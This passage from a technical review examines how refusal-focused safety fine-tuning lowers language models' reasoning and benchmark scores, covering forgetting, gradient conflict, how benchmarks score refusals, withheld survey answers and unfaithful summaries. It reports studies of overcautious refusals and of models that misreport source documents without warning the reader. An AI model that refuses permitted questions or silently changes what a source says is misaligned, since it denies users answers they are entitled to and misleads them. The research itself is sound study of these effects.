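so a 3% share moves the parameter 3% of the way from $a$ to $b$. In a final stage, the parameter starts at $a$ and each step closes a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining gap to $b$. After $t$ steps it has covered $1-(1-\eta)^t$ of the distance, which comes to 95% for 300 steps at $\eta = 0.01$. With steps a tenth as large, it comes to 26%.

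A real model has billions of parameters, and some settings of them probably fit both the refusals and the general data. Training on a mixture pushes the model towards such settings because the general examples keep contributing to the loss. In a final stage of pure refusals, the loss does not penalise damage to other skills.

### Refusals as part of a mixture

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open language models released in 2024, tested the effect of safety data in a large fine-tuning mixture. Of the mixture's 939,344 examples, 110,983 (11.8%) come from three safety datasets. Refusals make up a smaller share, because those datasets also contain harmless requests with helpful answers. The developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the full mixture, then repeated the training without the three datasets.

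| Test | With safety data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Safety average | 93.1 | 74.7 |

The average score on the eleven non-safety tests was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it. The developers concluded that the safety data had little effect on anything but safety. Both mathematics scores were higher without it, but by about a point at most, and the comparison used only one training run for each condition. The training set without the safety data probably still contained some refusals, since it included real conversations with GPT-4.

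The WildJailbreak team, whose safety dataset has 262,000 examples, varied the amount of safety data instead. They started with about 300,000 general examples and removed refusals with a keyword search, because some responses began by refusing and then complied. They then added up to 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two passes over each mixture. The refusal shares in the table are based on the assumption that the smaller samples had the same balance.

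| Safety examples | Refusal share | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49.5 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 59.1% |
| 20,000 | 3.1% | 49.2 | 31.5 | 45.9 | 6.9% |
| 40,000 | 5.9% | 49.1 | 29.5 | 42.7 | 6.3% |
| 80,000 | 10.5% | 49.5 | 33.5 | 42.8 | 4.4% |
| 120,000 | 14.3% | 49.3 | 29.5 | 42.1 | 3.8% |
| 160,000 | 17.4% | 49.7 | 33.5 | 40.8 | 5.7% |
| 200,000 | 20.0% | 49.7 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 3.1% |

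MMLU scores hardly changed. The lower GSM8K scores with safety data may be noise, since all the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 problems and a standard error of more than three points. In a second series with half as much general data, the model without safety data had the lowest GSM8K score (26.0), and the models with 2,000 to 60,000 safety examples scored between 28.0 and 32.5. Only BBH shows a consistent hint of harm from safety data, with scores falling by 2.6 points between the ends of the first series and by 2.3 points in the second.

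These results agree with the flat capability scores that Bianchi and colleagues found at shares of up to 9%. Developers still mix safety examples into general data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a fine-tuning set that combines safety examples with chat, instruction-following and reasoning data. The developers match the safety responses to the model's usual conversation format and remove samples with excessive refusal. The report gives no evidence of how the safety data affected capability.

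The Tülu 3 and WildJailbreak models don't write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Models that do might lose more from refusal training, so comparing them with these mixtures can't establish that training refusals last causes the larger losses below.

### A final stage of refusals

The main experiment in *Safety Tax* used s1.1-32B, a model that writes a long "thought" before each answer. Other researchers had made it by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked reasoning. The final training stage used 1,000 safety examples, repeated five times, and updated every parameter of the model. It took ten minutes on eight H200 processors.

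The study ran this stage with two datasets, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, every thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain's thoughts are long and differ from request to request. One discusses why someone might want classified information about FBI investigations, then concludes that the request should be declined. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions that received harmful answers.

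| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B, then direct refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 30.8 |

Direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by 30.9 points. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points and roughly halved the rate of harmful answers.

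On AIME24, the model's correct answers fell from 12 to 4 after training on direct refusals and to 9 after training on SafeChain. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 12 and 9 could easily be chance. MATH500 provides much firmer evidence, because the number of correct answers fell from 458 to 244.

After fine-tuning on direct refusals, the model scored lower on all three tests than it had before its reasoning training. Undoing the reasoning training would not by itself lower the scores that far, so the model would also need to have lost skills it had before that training.

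The study repeated the comparison on GPQA with two other reasoning models built from the same ancestor. Training on direct refusals lowered DeepSeek32B's score by 15.2 points and LIMO32B's by 14.6. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8.1 points, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model doesn't seem to have learned to refuse, that loss is hard to attribute to learning refusals.

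*Beyond SFT* (2025) found a similar pattern in other reasoning models. Safety fine-tuning often lowered scores on GPQA and AIME, and its effect on safety varied greatly with the dataset. But *Safety Tax* has no control in which the same model trains for five passes on 1,000 ordinary examples, so it can't separate the effect of refusals from that of any intensive final stage on narrow data.

### Why wrong labels do not explain the loss

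The final stage contained no mathematics problems, so none were mislabeled. A final safety stage changes $P(X)$, the mix of requests the model trains on, whereas label noise changes $P(\widetilde{Y}\mid X)$, the chance of each recorded decision on a given request. If the developer's policy is to refuse harmful requests, the refusals are correct.

A few doubtful cases may support the label-noise account. One DirectRefusal example refuses the request "Say something bad", which many developers would consider overcautious. We would expect a model trained on such mistakes to wrongly refuse similar requests. The mistakes wouldn't explain wrong algebra answers, although some of the lost points could be refusals that the test scored as wrong.

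The results from the two safety datasets are also hard to explain with a theory based on decisions. Both datasets mostly teach the model to refuse harmful requests, yet one lowered accuracy by over four times as much as the other. The datasets differ in their requests as well as their responses, so this is a less clean test than Kim and Kim's rewording of fixed examples.

Researchers have proposed that training on refusals could also affect a model's performance in mathematics through forgetting, conflicting gradients, imitation of short reasoning, and training text unlike the model's own.

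### Forgetting

Continued training can overwrite parameter values that earlier skills depend on. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) attributes the loss of usefulness after safety training partly to this kind of forgetting and partly to over-refusal.

The same problem occurs without any safety data. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared mixing problems with and without worked reasoning to training on the ones with reasoning last. Training on reasoning data last partly overwrote what the model had learned from the other problems. Models trained on the mixture scored worse at first, because the two kinds of data called for different response formats, but they reached higher scores after further reinforcement learning. Forgetting is also consistent with the earlier finding that the order of safety and knowledge refusals affects how much capability the model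 keeps.

A more direct test comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, who trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal. One version of the training updated every parameter, as in *Safety Tax*. The other used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

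Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $r$ is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. At rank 1, a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

Full fine-tuning again made the models safer and worse at reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe while keeping their mathematics, science and programming scores close to the original, with some small losses and some small gains. Both methods used the same refusals, so the damage must depend on how training changes the parameters as well as on what the examples contain. In the 14-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning spread its changes over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions in most layers.

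Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the problem, in which a linear model starts with the best weights for a base task and then trains on a safety task. The useful parts of the two tasks' inputs lie in orthogonal sets of directions, and each task's input also varies slightly at random in every direction outside its own set. If full fine-tuning continues until it converges, the loss on the safety task is zero, but the loss on the base task is at least $C$, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

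This happens because the directions that matter for the base task contain only random variation in the safety data. They don't help predict the safety targets, so training gradually reduces their weights to zero. Every label in this example is correct, so complete forgetting can occur without label noise.

The speed of forgetting depends on the size of that variation. If its standard deviation is a tenth of the useful input's, and the step size is just large enough to fit the safety task in one step, then each step in the same linear model removes 1% of the remaining base-task weights. After 100 steps, 37% of them are left. A short final stage may therefore end long before the complete forgetting in the theorem.

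For LoRA, a second theorem bounds the base-task loss by roughly

$$C \cdot \frac{\Delta}{d},$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of directions beyond those that the safety task needs, and $d$ measures how many directions the base skill is spread over. Nine surplus directions allow a loss of up to about 8% of $C$ at $d = 118.5$, but up to 58% at $d = 15.5$. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning is spread widely and refusal is not, which would explain why rank-1 training works so well.

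LoRA did not give a good trade-off for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without long reasoning. That fits the theory if following simple instructions uses few directions, but the study did not measure whether it does.

### Conflicting gradients

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise a loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ that of the reasoning loss $\ell_r$. A safety step of size $\eta$ changes the reasoning loss to

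$$\ell_r(\theta - \eta g_s) \approx \ell_r(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_s^{\top} H g_s,$$

where $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is the inner product of the gradients and $H$ describes the curvature of the reasoning loss. If the inner product is negative, the gradients conflict and the step makes reasoning worse.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, propose a training method that removes this conflict. Whenever the inner product is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

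$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

This is the smallest change that makes the inner product zero. For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the new safety gradient is $(0, 0.8)$, which removes only the part that opposed reasoning. The method also favours reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with safety, so that the correction removes less of the safety signal.

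SAVeR² briefly fine-tunes the model on 100 safety examples, then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses. Each reinforcement learning update combines safety problems with mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, so the design is mixed. The correction could not work without reasoning data to supply $g_r$.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

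| Version | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.80 | 39.76 |
| Full method | 93.06 | 33.73 |
| Without the gradient correction | 90.60 | 32.53 |
| Without reasoning data | 90.60 | 30.13 |

The gradient correction made only a small difference, raising the MATH500 score by about two and a half points and solving two more of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems. Sun and colleagues describe their method as eliminating the safety tax, but the model trained with the full method still solved ten fewer programming problems than the original model. Average capability was also slightly lower at this size (64.8 against 65.5), though it rose a little in the 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models.

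Their mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order term, leaving a possible loss that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. This loss could matter a great deal in a final stage. A model that has just finished reasoning training should have a small $g_r$ on that kind of data, so there is little first-order conflict to remove. Damage would then come mainly from the curvature term, which depends on how far the parameters move. This is an inference from the expansion above, and it makes the gradient account similar to the forgetting account.

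*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied the reverse case, in which fine-tuning on harmless examples erodes a model's refusals. For one model, choosing 100 examples with little gradient conflict lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 83.0% to 54.2%, but the rate had been zero before fine-tuning. Conflict affected how severe the damage was, but ordinary drift was enough to cause much of it. If capability behaves the same way, choosing refusals whose gradients don't conflict with those of mathematics examples would reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

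### Imitation of short reasoning

DirectRefusal trains a model to stop reasoning after six words. A model that stopped this early on mathematics problems would do badly even if it still had the ability to solve them.

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 100 look-alike requests, with answers and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They varied the thoughts before the refusals, which were long, short, empty, or a fixed checklist of eight harm categories. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench.

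| Model | Before | Long | Short | Checklist | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 54.4 |

Short thoughts were no worse than long ones, so brevity alone is not the problem. Leaving the thought empty seriously harmed the two largest models, but only on some tests. The 32-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score fell from 92.2 to 52.2, while its programming score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9 to 25.9, but its mathematics scores barely changed.

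These selective losses look more like a habit that takes over on certain kinds of prompt than a general loss of ability. Counting the words in the model's thoughts on each test would check this directly. The 7-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence that empty thoughts can be harmless, because attacks still succeeded against it as often as before and it may not have learned much from the refusals.

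The same study suggests that learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is an important factor in how much reasoning declines. Zhang and colleagues found that $5 \times 10^{-6}$ worked best for the 7-billion-parameter model, and reasoning declined markedly at higher rates. *Safety Tax* used $5 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times as large. At the lower rate, reasoning remained stable when the number of safety examples increased from 100 to 2,000.

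Leaving out the 100 harmless examples also had little effect on reasoning, but it raised over-refusal to as much as 54.7%. A few answered examples can therefore prevent much of the over-refusal, though the model's mathematical performance did not depend on them. At least for this model, a final training stage with no general data did not by itself cause a large loss of reasoning.

### Text unlike the model's own

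In the *Safety Tax* experiment, DeepSeek32B answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly after training on SafeChain, whose responses came from another DeepSeek model. *Safety Tax* conjectures that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. But the model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the drop in accuracy may have been small because the model learned little from SafeChain.

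*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2026, tested the conjecture with a method called DGR. The model that will undergo safety training first restates each thought and answer in its own words. A filter then replaces a rewrite with the original text if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them. Training is otherwise the same as in *Safety Tax*, including the learning rate and the five passes over the data.

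The researchers applied DGR to DirectRefusal and to two other datasets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Responses in STAR-1 include reasoning about written safety policies, and those in R1-ACT follow a fixed sequence of steps that includes judging whether the request is harmful. Before safety training, the model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

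| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting DirectRefusal restored most of the lost accuracy but slightly reduced safety. Accuracy on MATH500 had fallen from 81.4 to 10.2 with the original refusals, and was 65.6 with the rewritten ones. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 68.4 before safety training, 47.0 after the original refusals and 60.1 after the rewritten ones.

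This is good evidence that the responses matter, since the requests and the decision to refuse stayed the same, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. A reasoning model that restates a six-word thought will probably write a longer and more varied one, so DGR changes the length of the thoughts as well as who wrote them. The improvement was also much smaller for STAR-1, which already contained varied reasoning. If unfamiliar wording were the main problem, STAR-1 should have benefited more, unless its text was already close to the model's own.

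The study reports that reasoning gets worse as "distribution shift" grows. It measures shift by comparing the fine-tuned model's responses to MATH500 problems with the original model's, so the measure does not describe the training data. A model that gives short, wrong or evasive responses will score as very different from the original, whatever caused the problem, so part of the correlation is built into the measure.

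Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of original refusals rose from 100 to 600. In another experiment with 600 examples, it rose from 29.0% with none of the text rewritten to 66.4% with all of it rewritten. Accuracy with 600 original refusals differed by 12.6 points between the two experiments, so differences of about ten points may not mean much, but the gain from rewriting was 37.4 points.

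Over-refusal levelled off with far less data than the decline in reasoning did. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3% and cut the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 100% to 51.8%. Using all 1,000 examples lowered that share only to 49.8%, whereas reasoning was still getting worse between 100 and 600 examples. The two harms may therefore have different causes.

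The DGR researchers did not see the success with LoRA that Xue and Mirzasoleiman did when they trained s1.1-7B on the original refusals, using a version of LoRA that needs less memory. Neither safety nor reasoning changed much, and the model's scores were identical to its scores before this training on all three tests of safe responses and on two of the four reasoning tests. With rewritten refusals and the same method, safe responses rose to 98.7% and the average reasoning score was 59.2. The learning rate was lower than in full fine-tuning, so the original refusals may have had too little effect in that run. LoRA's protection of reasoning matters only if the model also learns to refuse.

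### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Mixing the same 1,000 refusals into general data, instead of training on them last, would show whether their position in training matters. The comparison would need the same starting model, learning rate and number of updates on refusals. The Tülu 3 experiments and *Safety Tax* differ in all three. But a benefit from mixing would not identify the mechanism, because general data would counteract forgetting, offset conflicting gradients and keep the model reasoning at length.

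More specific changes to the final stage could do that. Each row below lists a change to one feature of training on DirectRefusal, and the second column gives the explanation that most clearly predicts the change would improve reasoning scores.

| Change | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Restrict or shrink the parameter updates and keep the text the same | Forgetting |
| Remove only the part of each update that opposes reasoning, and keep the total size of the update the same | Conflicting gradients |
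| Replace the six-word thoughts with long ones by an unrelated model | Imitation of short reasoning |
| Use equally short thoughts in the model's own words | Text unlike the model's own |

All of the versions would have to reach the same level of safety, since a model that has learned less may also have lost less ability. The rank-1 LoRA results are the closest match to the first row, and they support forgetting as the explanation. SafeChain resembles the third row, but it used different requests and left the model much less safe.

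For the last row, familiarity should be measurable before training begins, for example as a response's average cross-entropy loss per token under the model's parameters at the start of the final stage. If unfamiliar text is the cause, this measure should predict the drop in accuracy among responses of equal length. A fixed thought complicates the test because it quickly becomes familiar during training.

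The experiments also need a final stage without refusals. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has a suitable design with three fine-tuning sets of 10,000 examples each. One contains only safety requests, another only general requests, and the third half of each. All three include written reasoning, with the same limit of 1,536 tokens. If the general set lowered mathematics scores as much as the safety set did, something other than refusals would be causing the harm.

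## Lost ability or withheld answers

Most tests score a refusal as a wrong answer. A lower capability score after safety training may therefore mean that the model has lost an ability, or only that it now declines questions it could have answered. Errors in the decision to refuse could directly explain the withheld answers, but not a lost ability.

### Splitting a score into refusals and errors

Let $\rho$ be the share of test questions that a model refuses, and $a$ its accuracy on the questions it answers. A refusal earns nothing, so the observed score is

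$$S = (1-\rho)\,a.$$

If a model with 80% accuracy starts refusing 5% of questions at random, its score falls to $0.95 \times 0.80$, or 76%, even though it is still 80% accurate on the questions it answers.

Refusals may instead fall on harder or easier questions than average. Let $A$ be the score the model would get if it answered everything, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ the accuracy it would have on the questions it refuses. Then

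$$S = A - \rho\,a_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here is the same model, with $A = 80\%$ and a 5% refusal rate:

| Accuracy it would have on the refused questions | Observed score | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 78.9% |
| 80% | 76% | 80.0% |
| 40% | 78% | 82.1% |
| 0% | 80% | 84.2% |

When refusals fall on harder questions, the score drops less, and accuracy on the answered questions rises without the model learning anything. That accuracy is therefore a poor measure of ability by itself. For example, full CRaFT training raised Llama 3's accuracy on the MMLU questions it answered from 67% to 85%, even though the model gave fewer correct answers overall. If training changed only which questions the model refused, it would have answered about 36% of the refused questions correctly.

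Since $a_{\text{ref}}$ cannot exceed 1, refusals alone cannot lower a score by more than the refusal rate. Refusals could account for the whole 42.8-point fall on MATH500 in *Safety Tax* only if the model refused at least 42.8% of the problems. The Llama 3 model that refused 95.75% of GSM8K problems could not have scored above 4.25%, however good its arithmetic was.

### How benchmarks count refusals

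*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks refusals as wrong so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its accuracy by skipping difficult ones. The rule also penalises some sensible responses. When the researchers removed the images from the questions, GPT-5 models sometimes replied that the figure was missing, and the benchmark counted those replies as errors.

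Reporting the refusal rate separately lets readers work out how counting refusals as failures affects the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests AI agents on security tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it counts refused attempts as failures but reports their share beside the score. If an agent succeeded in 30% of its attempts and refused 25%, it succeeded in 40% of those it did not refuse. The first refusal the software detects can end an attempt, so the results do not show whether the agent would have gone on to succeed.

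*RefusalBench* (2025) comes close to the formula above. Its answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model answers with a quality score of at least 4 out of 5. Finding the accuracy on answered questions requires the refusal rate for answerable questions alone, not the paper's overall refusal rate, which also includes questions that the model should refuse.

### Multiple-choice tests that hide refusals

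Some tests never ask the model to write a response. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) contains higher-level mathematics questions with three options each. For open-weight models, the researchers calculated the log-probability of each option $y$ given the question $x$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

and adjusted it for the option's length. The option with the highest value counted as the model's answer. They used generated text for closed models, because they had no access to those models' probabilities.

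A multiple-choice test that compares only the probabilities of the answer letters can never select a refusal, because a refusal is not among the options. Suppose a model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.90 as the first token of its response, "B" 0.06, and the other letters 0.04 in total. Under greedy decoding the model starts a refusal, but the test records its answer as B and marks it correct if B is right. A model could refuse every question in conversation and still keep its old score on such a test.

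The method dates from before chat models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that earlier language models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the options' probabilities instead. With chat models, the two methods can disagree. On MMLU, the models in that study generally scored higher on their written answers than on their first-token probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented written answers, and it warns against relying on them for sensitive subjects, where refusals are likely.

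The format of a question can also change whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open-ended and multiple-choice versions of questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Even when a model usually refused the open-ended version of a question, its most probable next token in the multiple-choice version was nearly always a letter. Letting the models generate a response instead of comparing probabilities would therefore not have revealed the refusals.

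Accuracy on the multiple-choice versions was about the same whether a model never, sometimes or usually refused the open-ended version. This suggests that the models still had the knowledge when they refused. Many of these refusals are correct under a policy that forbids help with weapons, so they are not noise, but mistaken refusals could hide knowledge in the same way.

If testers compared the probabilities of fixed options, a flat score on a test such as MMLU or BoolQ is good evidence that the knowledge survived safety training, but it does not show that a user would get an answer. Asking the same questions in open-ended form would help distinguish refusals from lost knowledge, because new refusals lower only the open-ended score, while lost knowledge should lower both. The comparison is less useful for long mathematics problems, where a model may need to reason for pages before any option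 becomes probable.

### Survey answers behind refusals

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to recover answers that models had in effect withheld. They put 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to 26 models, including several from successive training stages of the same model. The questions came with 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers classed 47 questions as benign, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive ones covered subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

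Each answer is a number on the survey's scale, which runs from $y_{\min}$ to $y_{\max}$. The researchers scored a model's answer $\hat y$ by its distance from the average human answer in the country concerned:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat y - y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}.$$

On a scale from 1 to 4 with a human average of 3.0, an answer of 2 scores 0.67.

When a model refused, its answer was calculated from the probabilities it had assigned to each number on the scale as the first token of its response. Suppose the numbers 1 to 4 had probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.9 went to refusal words. Rescaled to add up to 1, the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. The average of the four numbers, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.8, which scores 0.93.

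On the sensitive questions, the answers recovered from refusals scored 0.718 on average, while the answers models actually gave scored 0.690. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues call this the *alignment veto*, meaning that safety training blocks an answer the model has already formed. On average, then, lacking an answer was not the reason the models refused.

The researchers found only a small difference, 0.025, between refused and answered cases of the same sensitive question when they used the same probability measure for both. This is equivalent to less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The difference disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions that three language models had rated as sensitive, although the refused cases still scored better on a measure that compares whole distributions of answers instead of averages.

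The measurements have other weaknesses. Reversing the order of the answer labels changed one model's score on a sensitive question by 0.147 on average, so results for single questions are unreliable. Human reviewers also found that 136 of 500 supposed refusals contained an answer, such as a disclaimer followed by "if I had to estimate, I would say 3". These misclassified answers don't seem to explain the gap, which grew slightly, to 0.030, when the researchers excluded suspected cases throughout the data.

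OLMo-32B, an open model with published versions from each training stage, illustrates the accuracy formula most clearly. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Preference training uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The last column is the score on answered questions multiplied by the share of questions answered.

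| After this stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score on answered questions | Score if refusals earn zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.543 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.545 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.429 |

A benchmark that scored refusals as zero would show a large loss in the last stage, though the answers the model still gave were about as accurate as before. The model might have refused the questions it would have answered badly, which would have inflated the figures in the middle column. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues checked for this in the smaller OLMo-7B by keeping only the cases that every version answered. The score still rose, from 0.513 before any fine-tuning to 0.581 after preference training.

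Some poor results had nothing to do with refusals. The models readily answered nine of the 29 sensitive questions, mostly about gender equality, but their answers were far from the survey averages, so removing every refusal would not improve those results. They often refused another 11 questions but were reasonably accurate when they did answer them. In the country results, the models were most accurate about Palestine and also refused questions about it most often, so one number is not enough to describe both accuracy and refusals.

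When Zahraei, Tur and colleagues suppressed refusal inside a finished model, it gave answers that its probabilities had already favoured. This is further evidence that the information was still available, but they also found signs that training had partly altered how the models represent differences between countries. They conclude that training may both block answers and erase information.

Mistaken refusals concentrated on sensitive subjects could produce most of this pattern, because they would raise the refusal rate there and leave the remaining answers unchanged. However, the study does not establish that the refusals were mistakes, since a developer may want a model to avoid rating whether homosexuality is justifiable. It also does not trace them to refusal targets in the fine-tuning data. OLMo-32B refused least right after supervised fine-tuning, and most of the increase came in later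 stages that do not simply imitate target responses. The results also concern opinions that a single number can express, whereas a withheld proof could not be recovered from the probabilities of its first token.

### Summaries that change the source

A model can also fail to do what the user asked even when it doesn't refuse. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents to test this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Both documents in a pair use the same text, written like a report on a large study, but make opposite or conflicting claims. In one pair, the first document concludes that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the second concludes that the Sun orbits the Earth.

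They asked 22 models, counting each training stage separately, to summarise every document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the document's claim at full strength, even if it separately noted that the claim was false. The *faithfulness gap* is the percentage of summaries that are faithful when the model accepts the claim, minus the percentage when it rejects the claim. The table gives results for Tülu 3 models with 8 billion parameters.

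| Training | Faithful, claim accepted | Faithful, claim rejected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without safety data | 94.5% | 90.7% | 3.8 |
| Supervised, standard data | 95.9% | 89.6% | 6.3 |
| Then preference training | 96.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 96.4% | 73.2% | 23.2 |

The gap was modest after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that introduces refusal targets, and four times as large after preference training. After preference training, it was 52.4 points on safety subjects such as health misinformation and stereotypes, 21.0 on mathematics and plain facts, and slightly below zero on contested opinions.

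Zahraei, Singh and colleagues sorted the unfaithful responses by type, so subtraction shows how much each type contributes to the 26.1-point gap. The contributions add up to 26.0 because of rounding.

| Type of response | Claim accepted | Claim rejected | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the opposite of the claim without notice | 2.0% | 18.5% | 16.5 |
| Weakens the claim, e.g. "alleges" for "confirmed" | 1.1% | 5.7% | 4.6 |
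| Adds a correction at the end | 0.2% | 3.3% | 3.1 |
| Inserts a judgement such as "falsely" | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.8 |
| Refuses | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

In the most common failure, the model misreports a document without warning the reader. For example, one document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o was told to report only what the document stated, but it wrote that a study had found evidence refuting this claim.

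Noise in the decision to refuse or answer cannot produce the Tülu 3 gap, because the model answered every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, refused 19.4% of the documents whose claims it rejected. It summarised 99% of the other documents faithfully, so refusals account for at least 18 points of its 32.3-point gap, which was the largest. A change in the refusal decision could explain that part, whether or not the developer would consider those refusals mistakes.

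Many capability tests would miss the rewritten summaries. A search for refusal phrases would find none, and a test of factual knowledge would score the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun as correct. The formula for observed accuracy has no separate term for an answer that is true but misreports its source.

### Removing the safety data

To test whether safety data causes the gap, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues also trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B on the Tülu 3 data, with and without the safety examples. These models' gaps are not directly comparable with those of the released Tülu 3 models.

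| Training | Safety data | Safety score | Capability score | Overall gap | Gap on safety subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Kept | 88.2 | 67.4 | 9.7 | 17.1 |
| Supervised | Removed | 49.6 | 59.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| Preference | Kept | 80.1 | 64.3 | 21.8 | 40.4 |
| Preference | Removed | 48.4 | 59.1 | 20.2 | 32.9 |

Without the safety data, about 90% of the overall gap remained after supervised fine-tuning and 93% after preference training. These reductions, of 1.0 and 1.6 points, are small enough to be due to chance. On safety subjects, the reduction after preference training was larger, at 7.5 points, but four-fifths of the gap remained. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from something else in the training, although Zahraei, Singh and colleagues call safety data a primary driver of unfaithful summaries on these subjects.

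Refusals may account for even less than these reductions suggest, because the filter removed much more than refusals. The researchers used a language model to label each training response and discarded those with warnings, disclaimers, moral reasoning or redirection to safer alternatives. They also discarded any response that the model had not confidently judged free of such content. The experiment cannot separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of removing this other material.

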